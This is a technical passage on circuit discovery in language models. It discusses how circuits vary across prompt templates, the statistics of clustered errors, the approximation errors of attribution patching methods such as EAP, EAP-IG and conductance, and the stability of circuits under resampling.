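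They applied this to IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and two orders of names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name that the model should produce comes first. In the other order, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it comes second. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clusters, one for each order, and showed no clear grouping by wording within them. The circuits in Pythia-160M fell into more, smaller clusters that followed the wording. The same prompts therefore need to be grouped differently for each model, and a researcher can't tell from the prompts alone which grouping a model needs.

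One head in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, helps to produce the name in both orders but receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, that mark would be wrong, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The difference between the signals doesn't depend on the labels, though, and a list of heads would have missed it. (Whether it amounts to a different mechanism is a separate question.)

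Larger models show a similar dependence on the input, but not for every change to it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested it on other variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

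The overall rate is weak evidence about tasks in general, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from one task, entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to name the content of one box. For sequence completion, by contrast, all nine pairs worked in both directions. Rai and colleagues also count any loss of faithfulness larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small losses. Others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap between the circuits fell gradually with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth, so here too the variation is continuous.

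Good faithfulness on pooled data doesn't rule out such differences. Rai and colleagues built a dataset for Llama-3.1-8B that was half addition and half entity binding. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone had 0.12 on addition. Yet the circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Averaging had combined the two separate circuits, and almost all of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of them.

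Researchers who don't know which prompts belong together can cluster them by their individual edge scores before averaging. Rai and colleagues tried this without giving the clustering algorithm the variant labels. In all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, the two variants' prompts fell mostly into different clusters. For the remaining pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from a random split of the prompts. Clustering therefore seems able to find strong differences but not subtle ones.

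### Can one circuit cover a whole task?

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in countless templates and new templates may use new circuits. An intervention on a known circuit could then fail on a sentence of an unfamiliar form, as in the exchange between the "senators" and "teachers" prompts. In the ICML abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they call finding a comprehensive circuit impossible, but in the full paper they write that it "may be challenging".

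The evidence supports the more cautious wording. A task with countless templates may need only a few circuits. The SVA templates formed only two groups, and if there are no others, two circuits would cover the task. To find out, researchers would have to test many templates they hadn't used to find the circuits, preferably from natural text, and see whether new groups keep appearing.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether a different way of training could make a model use one circuit for all templates. In 2025, Gao and colleagues had trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero and found that these sparse models have smaller task circuits. One possible reason is that a model with few connections has to merge its circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on two Python tasks: closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it,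 and predicting what follows "else" or "elif".

They compared a dense model with a sparse one that had a similar test loss and 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million. On the quotation task, the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the other task, it was 0.39 in both models. Among the sparse models, as the number of nonzero parameters fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, this overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the sparsest models may just use the same few parts for many purposes.

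These results give no sign that sparsity merges the circuits, but they don't show a sharp separation either. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, and two random selections of that size would have an overlap index of only about 0.03. The circuits were almost perfectly faithful at that size, so they may include many edges that the task doesn't need, and the overlap partly depends on how the method ranks those edges.

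### Treating templates as clusters

Prompts that share a template are not independent draws, and statisticians call such a group a cluster. For the invented edge, the mean over 1,000 prompts in 4 templates has a variance of

0.16 / 4 + 0.09 / 1,000 = 0.0401,

so the standard error is 0.20. With 1,000 prompts in 20 templates it is 0.09. The formula for independent prompts gives 0.016 in both cases.

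| Templates | Prompts in each | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent prompts | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.36 to 1.64 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.09 | 31 | 0.81 to 1.19 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 | 148 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 1,000 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

The intervals assume that the template means are roughly normal. With only four templates, the interval is even wider than the standard error suggests, because four means give a poor estimate of their spread.

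In practice nobody knows the values 0.16 and 0.09 in advance, but a clustered standard error doesn't require them. When all templates have the same number of prompts, the researcher can treat each template's mean as one observation. Suppose the four means are 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5. Their squared distances from the overall mean of 1.0 add up to 0.52. Dividing by 3 gives their variance, 0.173, and dividing that by 4 gives the variance of the overall mean, 0.043. The standard error is the square root of 0.043, or 0.21.

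Researchers also use this correction for language models' benchmark scores, where a cluster may be a single question that a model answers several times. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing such scores. It credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with deriving the methods and notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. In the example with four templates, the ratio is nearly 13, because each template contributes 250 prompts.

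A cluster bootstrap does the same job for results that have no simple formula, such as a circuit's faithfulness. It draws whole templates with replacement, takes all prompts from each template drawn, and repeats the analysis. An ordinary bootstrap draws single prompts, so each resampled dataset contains all four templates in nearly equal proportions. It therefore captures little of the variation between templates and gives a standard error of about 0.015. The cluster bootstrap also underestimates this variation when there are few clusters. With four templates, there are only 35 different combinations to draw, and the estimated variance between templates is on average a quarter too low.

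Neither tool helps if the researcher chooses the wrong clusters. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the circuits depend on the order of the names, and a template defined by wording alone would contain both orders. Because these two orders are the only possibilities, not a sample from a larger set, it makes more sense to report a mean score for each than to include the difference in a standard error. The same applies to the two groups of SVA templates. If all of a researcher's templates belong to one group, the researcher can't learn from a standard error that the other group exists.

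### Why faithfulness varies so much between prompts

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average performance, but its faithfulness on single prompts can vary even more than the edge scores do. Wu and colleagues credit this observation to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). To test whether this happens because a circuit based on average scores suits some prompts better than others, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit of the same target size for each prompt. Unfaithfulness still varied widely. Within one SVA template, it was low for most prompts but about 20 for one of them.

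The cause lies mainly in the definition. Let Q be the change in the output measure from the corrupted to the clean prompt in the full model, and Q′ the same change with only the circuit active. Unfaithfulness is then

U = |1 − Q′/Q| = |Q − Q′| / |Q|.

Suppose the circuit misses the model's change by 0.1. Dividing this gap by Q gives a U of 0.2 if Q is 0.5, but a U of 20 if Q is 0.005.

The value for a single prompt can also change erratically as the circuit grows. For the prompt with the extreme value, U was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by coincidence, then stop matching it when more edges are added. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues assign each circuit size the worst value found at that size or any larger one.

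Wu and colleagues found that the ratio U tends to be highest where |Q| is close to zero. The gap itself, |Q − Q′|, tends to increase with |Q|. The prompts with the highest U are therefore not usually the ones where the circuit's output is furthest from the model's, so they call the variation largely benign.

A small denominator is only part of the reason for the pattern. Within a template, the most important edges contribute much more on prompts with a large Q, while the contributions of minor edges hardly change. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling. On a prompt with a small Q, the minor edges account for a larger share of the total, so a circuit of a given size leaves out a larger share of it. This suggests that part of the variation in edge scores within a template reflects how strongly the model responds to the prompt.

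The correlations generally have the expected sign across templates, circuit sizes, three tasks and two models, but many are not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues attribute this to templates on which all circuits already do well. For Greater-Than, the gap first rises with |Q| and then falls, and they left out the upper 30% of the range when calculating that correlation. Their explanation is convincing for extreme values of U, but some failures still matter. If the model only slightly prefers the right answer, a small gap can make the circuit prefer the wrong one, which is a problem for someone who wants to explain or control the model's answer to that particular prompt.

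Measured faithfulness also depends on how researchers average it over prompts. Suppose a circuit has Q′ = 0.4 on a prompt where Q = 0.5, and Q′ = 0.105 on one where Q = 0.005. The values of U are 0.2 and 20, so their average is 10.1, almost entirely because of the weak prompt. Wu and colleagues prefer to sum Q′ and Q separately over all prompts before dividing, as Hanna and colleagues do. This gives weak prompts less weight and matches the way discovery methods average edge scores. But both sums here are 0.505, so the circuit appears perfect although it is off by 0.1 on each prompt. Dividing the average absolute gap, 0.1, by the average |Q|, 0.2525, gives 0.40. The weak prompt doesn't dominate this figure, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

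## How much error do fast approximations add?

Exact patching is simple but slow. According to Méloux and colleagues, it takes two forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt) for each edge and each input pair. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 pairs, that is 2 × 32,491 × 100, or about 6.5 million forward passes. Half of these are clean runs, which a researcher can compute once per pair and store, but that still leaves more than 3 million patched runs. EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 300 passes for the same 100 pairs. The backward pass works through the model in reverse to compute gradients, which describe how fast the output would change with each internal value.

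### EAP follows a tangent

Let a be the value that an edge carries in the clean run and a′ its value in the corrupted run. Imagine moving the edge gradually from a to a′ while the model processes the clean prompt as usual, and let F(t) be the output measure when the edge holds a + t(a′ − a). The exact score is then S = F(1) − F(0). A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

F(1) − F(0) = F′(0) + ½F″(0) + higher-order terms,

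and EAP keeps only the first term:

G = F′(0) = (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a, with the gradient taken in the clean run.

EAP draws the tangent at the clean end of the curve and extends it to the corrupted end. It is fast because a single backward pass yields the gradient at every component's input. Each edge's score is then the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input.

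EAP's linearisation error consists of the terms it drops. The tangent overstates the effect if the curve flattens on the way to the corrupted value and understates it if the curve gets steeper. For example, the tangent understates the effect when an attention head gives one position a weight of 0.01 and that position's attention score rises by 4.6. The weight rises to about 0.5, but the slope at the starting point predicts a rise of less than 0.05. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only once the score changes by about log(1/α).

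When the gradient is zero, EAP misses the effect entirely. Syed and colleagues point out that this happens to every edge if the output measure is the KL divergence, which is how far the patched model's probabilities are from the unpatched model's. The divergence is zero in the unpatched model and can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where all gradients are zero. They therefore use measures such as the logit difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that with those measures too, the EAP score is small wherever the clean gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters.

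### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients between the two inputs, following a technique called integrated gradients (IG). In the usual version, the researcher blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts (the vectors that the model starts from) in m steps and takes a gradient at each:

G_IG = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂Y/∂a, evaluated at the inputs x_corr + (k/m)(x − x_corr), for k = 1 to m.

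A second version interpolates the activations instead of the inputs. A third, which Méloux and colleagues call clean-corrupted, averages the gradients at only the two ends.

A hypothetical edge with F(t) = t³ illustrates which errors averaging can and cannot correct. Its exact effect is 1, and its gradient at t is 3t².

| Where the gradients are taken | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Clean end only (EAP) | 0 |
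| Both ends | 1.5 |
| Halfway point only | 0.75 |
| 5 steps, gradient at the clean end of each | 0.72 |
| 10 steps, gradient at the clean end of each | 0.855 |
| 5 steps, gradient in the middle of each | 0.99 |
| 10 steps, gradient in the middle of each | 0.9975 |

The zero for EAP is pure linearisation error. The shortfalls in the last four rows are numerical error, which comes from replacing an integral with a sum and disappears as the number of steps grows. Doubling the number of steps cuts this error to about a half if the gradients come from the ends of the steps, and to about a quarter if they come from the midpoints. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for this reason, which adds no computation, and notes that the original implementation of EAP-IG does not. In the table, a single gradient at the halfway point gives an error of −0.25, and averaging the gradients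 at both ends gives +0.5, which is −2 times as large. *Whose Effect Is It?* derives the same ratio, to leading order, for patches of a whole hidden state on mirrored sets of prompt pairs.

Researchers differ widely in how many steps they use to approximate the integral. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses 10, while Wu and colleagues use 200. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compared sampled with exact integrals for image classifiers and found average errors of 25–45%. Those integrals were for pixels, so the figures don't carry over to circuits. Doubling the number of steps is an easy check in both settings. If the scores don't change, the numerical error is small.

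A stable score can still be wrong. Suppose the logit difference is the product of two edge values, u and v, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching u alone reduces the product from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is a drop of 1. EAP gets this right because the product is linear in u. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted inputs, so u and v fall together. The slope with respect to u is v, which averages 0.5 along this path, so EAP-IG estimates an effect of 0.5 with any large number of steps. The estimate differs from the exact score because EAP-IG integrates along a path on which every edge changes, whereas the exact score changes one edge and the others change only as a result.

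Interpolating a single edge's activation avoids this mismatch, since the integral of F′ from 0 to 1 is exactly F(1) − F(0). *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* patches in each intermediate activation, recomputes the output and takes a new gradient. But doing this for one edge at a time requires several runs per edge, while exact patching requires one. Moving many activations together saves runs but reintroduces the mismatch.

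### Do approximate scores contain more noise?

Méloux and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 small, EAP scores generally had lower means and standard deviations than the exact scores but a higher CV, often above 1 instead of about 0.5. They conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio is often below 1.

Independent noise would raise the standard deviation, so the approximation must also shrink the differences between inputs. A regression of the approximate on the exact scores separates the two effects:

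G = α + βS + η, so Var(G) = β²Var(S) + Var(η).

Here β is the slope, and η is the part of the approximate score that no linear function of the exact score can explain. Since Var(η) can't be negative, Var(G) can be smaller than Var(S) only if β is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the slope for the invented edge is 0.3. Then real differences between inputs account for 0.3² × 0.25 = 0.0225 of the approximate variance of 0.13, or about 17%, and the other 83% is error. The intercept α is zero because 0.3 × 1.0 equals the approximate mean of 0.3.

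But the slope of 0.3 is an assumption. The same means and variances also fit a slope of 0.72 and an intercept of −0.42, with almost no noise. The CV would still be 1.2, because the approximation would subtract a constant from the mean but keep most of the variation between inputs. The published comparison therefore shows that EAP distorts the scores, but not how much of the distortion is noise. If Méloux and colleagues' exact and approximate scores cover the same input pairs, a regression for each edge would measure that share.

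### How large are the errors?

Syed and colleagues had earlier compared EAP scores with exact scores across edges, rather than inputs, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That would be the opposite of what Méloux and colleagues found.

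The slope alone doesn't support this inference. A regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. With R² = 0.27, the correlation is 0.52, so the standard deviations must be nearly equal, and the slope is low mainly because the correlation is low. Syed and colleagues have better evidence for a few outlying edges. They moved these edges step by step from clean to corrupted and found curves that flatten, so the tangent overshoots there. EAP can evidently err in both directions.

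EAP applies a general method, attribution patching, to edges. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of attribution patching, mostly on attention heads. Their main measure is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. The table gives some of their results in percent.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | IG for each head, 10 steps |
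|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not feasible |

The error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% across all 14 combinations of model and task, so researchers can't use an error estimate from one task for another.

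The second-order methods add the next Taylor term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang show that this term depends mainly on the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%. A single correction can also overshoot when the patch is large, as it did for Pythia-410M on IOI. Splitting the patch into K steps divides the theoretical error bound by K².

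For some tasks, neither the five-step correction nor IG reduces the error much. Both follow the path of a single component, so both should converge to the exact effect. For Pythia-410M on IOI, however, the error of IG was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.8% with about 40 units of compute. Either the curve changes very abruptly somewhere, or most of the remaining error has a source other than integration.

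The practical case for the correction is weaker than the theoretical one. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for one corrected score. If the clean and corrupted activations are stored, one forward pass gives the exact effect of that head. They also propose a reliability score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|G|), to select the components that need correcting, and report 97% of the full gain with 28% of the computation. But the numerator of the score is twice the absolute size of the correction, so computing the score already requires the computation for the one-step correction. The score seems more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off.

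Approximations with errors of this size can still identify most of the important components. For IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. But it underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4, which moved that head from 7th place to 27th. For Greater-Than, the estimated top five heads overlapped with the exact top five by only 70% on average.

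### Conductance

Wu and colleagues trace part of the trouble with EAP-IG to the way it weights its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies every gradient by the same share of the activation's total change, even if most of that change happens in one part of the path. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

G_cond = Σ (∂Y/∂a at step k) × (a at step k+1 − a at step k).

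Suppose a model's output is the sum of two branches, and the input x moves from 0 to 1. In the first branch, the edge carries y = x² and contributes y² to the output. In the second, the edge carries y = x and contributes 0.9y.

| | Exact effect | IG | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 1 | ∫ 2x² dx = 2/3 | ∫ 2x² · 2x dx = 1 |
| Second branch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

IG ranks the second branch above the first, although patching the first has the larger effect. In the first branch, the gradient 2y is largest near the end of the path, where y also changes fastest, so weighting all points equally counts that part too little. Conductance weights each gradient by the actual change in y, so by the chain rule the integral equals the total change in the branch.

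This is the idea behind Wu and colleagues' theorem. A scoring method has additive order preservation if, whenever the output is a sum of branches, the branch with the larger effect gets the larger absolute score. Conductance has this property, but IG doesn't. (The two IG values in the printed counterexample are three times too large, but their order is correct.) The theorem concerns only rankings. Wu and colleagues note that squaring every conductance score would also preserve the order.

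Real networks also multiply and normalise their branches, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those operations. In the earlier product example, the conductance of u is 0.5, the same as its IG score, while its exact effect is 1. Conductance divides the total change in the output among the edges, so the scores of u and v add up to 1. Exact effects don't have to add up to the total change, and here they sum to 2.

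Wu and colleagues tested whether CEAP gives more stable circuits than EAP-IG. They drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit for each subset, and computed the Jaccard index of each pair of circuits at every circuit size. They did this for four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on SVA, IOI and Greater-Than, keeping the templates separate. The overlaps with CEAP were higher than with EAP-IG or about equal.

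The six overlaps are not independent, because they come from only four circuits and each circuit enters three of them. The experiment also compares circuits only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the scores are closer to exact patching. A method with a large but constant bias would score well on this comparison. Wu and colleagues checked that CEAP's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, which rules out a method that picks the same irrelevant edges every time, but CEAP's circuits were not consistently better at this than EAP-IG's. The theorem doesn't explain the gain in stability either, since a method can rank edges wrongly in the same way on every sample.

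### Other gradient methods

Several alternative methods change the backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients. GIM changes how gradients flow through softmax and normalisation, and EAP-GP is designed to reduce the saturation that makes clean gradients vanish. According to Zhang and Wang, RelP and EAP-GP produce more faithful circuits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) instead uses a spectral analysis of the gradients.

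A method can find faithful circuits without accurately estimating each component's exact score. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM had significantly larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For IOI in GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. GIM was designed to produce faithful circuits made of edges, so these errors don't make it a poor tool for finding circuits. But readers shouldn't treat its scores for single heads as estimates of patching effects, or take higher faithfulness as a sign of smaller approximation error.

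### Auditing a sample of edges

Researchers who can't patch every edge can measure the approximation error on a subset. Exact scores for 200 edges on 100 pairs take 20,000 patched runs, less than 1% of the number needed for all edges of GPT-2 small. Comparing these with the approximate scores gives the mean error, slope and residual variance for each of the 200 edges.

The audit should include edges with low approximate scores. If it covers only the edges at the top of the list, it can expose overestimates but will miss severe underestimates, like that of the head that fell from 7th place to 27th. One way to include low-scoring edges is to sort all the edges by approximate score, divide them into groups of equal size and sample from each. A fully random sample would contain few important edges, because most edges have almost no effect.

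### Calibration

Researchers can also use an audit to correct scores they have not checked. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) develops two such corrections, called GUIDED-AP, which rely on regularities in the error e = S − G. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt.

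One way to correct the estimates for a single prompt is to patch a stratified sample of components, add the sample's median error to every estimate outside the sample, and use the remaining patching budget on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this gave a 17–26% lower average error than using the whole budget on the largest estimates. The correction helps only if most errors on the prompt have the same sign. It improves the sizes of the estimated effects more than their ranking, because the unpatched components all shift by the same amount and keep their order by signed score.

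The other correction is for average effects over many prompts, which most circuit studies estimate. The researcher measures each component's exact effect on a set of calibration prompts, computes the mean error of the approximation (exact minus approximate) and adds it to the component's average approximate score on new prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% on factual completion. The calibration prompts must be representative. A wrong correction can make a component's average less accurate, since it helps only if it has the same sign as the true mean error and is less than twice as large.

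For the invented edge, the mean error S − G is 0.7, and adding it to the approximate mean of 0.3 restores the exact mean of 1.0. Dividing the approximate mean by the slope of 0.3 also gives 1.0. The two corrections may disagree on a new population. If the exact mean there is 0.5 and the relation between the scores is unchanged, the approximate mean is 0.15. Division gives the correct 0.5, while adding 0.7 gives 0.85. But division also magnifies noise. The variance of a single corrected score becomes 0.13/0.09 = 1.44, nearly six times the exact variance.

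The correction also has its own standard error, which is √(0.23/50) = 0.07 for an error variance of 0.23 and 50 calibration pairs. Scoring a million more prompts with the approximation would not reduce it.

### Control variates

Statisticians have a general method for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones. It uses the cheap measurement as a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and whose mean is known more precisely. Suppose a researcher has approximate scores on N pairs and exact scores on n of them. The estimate is

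μ̂ = S̄_n + b(Ḡ_N − Ḡ_n),

where the bars denote averages over n or N pairs. If the n pairs happen to have unusually low approximate scores, their exact scores are probably low as well, and the second term makes up for that. The bias of the approximation cancels because it is in both Ḡ_N and Ḡ_n. With the best choice of b, which is Cov(S, G)/Var(G), the variance is

(Var(S)/n) × (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

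where ρ is the correlation between the exact and approximate scores. The gain therefore depends on the square of the correlation. For the invented edge, with 100 exact and 10,000 approximate scores:

| Correlation | Best b | Standard error | Exact pairs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control variate | – | 0.050 | 100 |
| 0.42 (slope 0.3) | 0.58 | 0.046 | 121 |
| 0.83 (slope 0.6) | 1.15 | 0.028 | 318 |

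At the weaker correlation, 10,000 approximate scores improve the estimate only as much as 21 additional exact ones would. With b = 1 instead of the best value, the standard error is 0.048, barely better than with exact scores alone, and at an even lower correlation it could be worse.

To correct averages, Zhang and colleagues propose adding the mean of S − G on the calibration prompts to the average of G on the others, which is in effect a control variate with b = 1. They report that using the calibration measurements directly as average effects gave errors 6 to 15 times larger. If both sets of prompts come from the same population, a gap that large means the error of attribution patching varied far less from prompt to prompt than the effects did. For those heads, most of the approximation error was a stable bias, unlike the error for the invented edge with a slope of 0.3. It is unknown whether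 the same is true of the edges in GPT-2 small, but a paired audit would answer that question.

Control variates and calibration make sense only when there are many edges to score, because the gradient pass saves compute by covering all edges at once. For a single edge, EAP takes two forward passes and a backward pass per prompt pair, and exact patching takes three forward passes. A researcher who has narrowed the search to a few edges can patch them on every prompt.

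## Why does a new sample of inputs give a different circuit?

Even with exact scores on every prompt, the circuit depends on the rule used to select edges. A new sample of prompts may change an edge's average score by only a few percent, but that can be enough to remove the edge from the circuit.

### Small shifts at the cut-off

Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and two candidates have true mean scores of 1.05 and 1.00. Both have a variance of 0.25 across inputs, like the invented edge. With 25 independent prompts, each average has a standard error of √(0.25/25) = 0.1. If the two averages err independently, their difference has a standard error of √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14, nearly three times the true difference of 0.05. The weaker edge then comes out ahead with probability

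Φ(−0.05 / 0.14) = 0.36,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two researchers with 25 prompts each would pick different edges 46% of the time. With 100 prompts the risk of a wrong order is still 24%, and with 400 it is 8%.

Treating the two scores as independent is a simplification, because both come from the same prompts. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, part of the error cancels out. With 25 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the risk from 36% to 31%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 39%.

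The number of edges that change places depends on how crowded the cut-off is. Let g be the number of edges per unit of score near the cut-off and s the standard error of their averages. An edge with a true mean x above the cut-off enters the circuit with probability Φ(x/s). The probability that it enters in a first sample and not in a second is therefore Φ(x/s) × (1 − Φ(x/s)). Adding this up over all the edges near the cut-off gives the expected number of edges that the second circuit loses and replaces with others:

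r ≈ g × s / √π ≈ 0.56 × g × s.

With 200 edges per unit of score and a standard error of 0.1, r is about 11. Two circuits of k edges that differ by r exchanges share k − r edges, and k + r edges appear in at least one of them, so the Jaccard index is

J = (k − r) / (k + r).

For k = 100 and r = 11, J is 0.80. Using four times as many prompts would halve s and raise J to 0.89. Solving the formula for r/k gives (1 − J)/(1 + J), so an index of 0.8 means about 11% of the edges were exchanged, and 0.56 means about 28%. The exchanged edges in this example have nearly equal effects, so swapping one for another may hardly change what the circuit does.

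With greedy selection and pruning, edges can enter or leave the circuit in groups. Suppose three edges with high scores reach the output only through a fourth edge, whose score is close to the cut-off. If the fourth edge isn't selected on a new sample, pruning also removes the other three, even though their scores haven't changed.

Méloux and colleagues use a rule that also lets circuit size vary. It starts with the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and adds the next-highest edges, up to a total of 2,000, until the list contains a path from the input to the output. A single low-scoring edge needed to complete the path can therefore determine how many edges are added. With EAP-IG and ordinary patching, their final circuits had between 1 and 26 edges.

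### Bootstrap samples, fresh samples and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and to the base and instruction-tuned (Instruct) versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data by bootstrapping the original dataset, generating fresh datasets, or replacing prompts with paraphrases. After each change, they reran the whole discovery procedure, then compared every pair of circuits. The table gives the average Jaccard index and the average circuit error for the bootstrapped and fresh datasets. The edge counts come from single runs without resampling.

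| Model and task | Edges | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, fresh data | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Greater-Than | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Llama, IOI | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
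| Llama, SVA | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama Instruct, SVA | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Averaged over models and tasks, the Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh data and 0.799 for paraphrases. The average circuit errors were 0.440, 0.300 and 0.150, respectively. Paraphrasing therefore seems to do the least damage and to halve the error compared with fresh data.

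But the averages don't cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, because a grammar generates them, and SVA is the task on which the Llama circuits' outputs most often differ from the model's. On the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments share, the average Jaccard index is about 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data and 0.80 for paraphrases, and the average circuit errors are about 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15. Paraphrases therefore appeared to give a lower circuit error than fresh data almost entirely because they left out SVA. The low overlap of the bootstrap circuits is even more pronounced on the shared combinations.

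An index of 0.80 also seems to conflict with the sharp differences that Wu and colleagues found between templates. They cite Méloux and colleagues for the claim that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but paraphrased datasets are among the most stable conditions in these averages. The two findings are compatible if each paraphrased dataset still contains a mixture of wordings, because averages over two similar mixtures can agree closely even when the individual wordings rely on different edges.

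### Why did the bootstrap circuits differ so much?

Bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. If the original dataset has n prompts whose scores have variance s², the average score of a bootstrap sample has variance s²/n around the original average, while the average of a fresh sample has variance Var(S)/n around the population mean. Since s² estimates the population variance Var(S), two bootstrap averages should on average be about as far apart as two fresh ones. The formula s²/n already accounts for some prompts occurring several times in a bootstrap sample and others not at all.

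Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompt distribution. This can't explain the gap, because fresh datasets also contain sampling noise, and any real difference between their prompt distributions would add to it.

One possible cause is that the fresh datasets were larger. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but they can be roughly estimated from the spread of the circuit errors. If a fixed circuit disagrees with the model on a share p of prompts, its measured error on n independent prompts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For GPT-2 small on SVA, the circuit was the same in every run, so all the variation in its error came from the test prompts. Under the bootstrap, the error had a mean of 0.08 and a variance of 0.0005, which implies about 150 prompts. With fresh data, the mean was 0.06 and the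 variance was 0.00022, which implies about 260.

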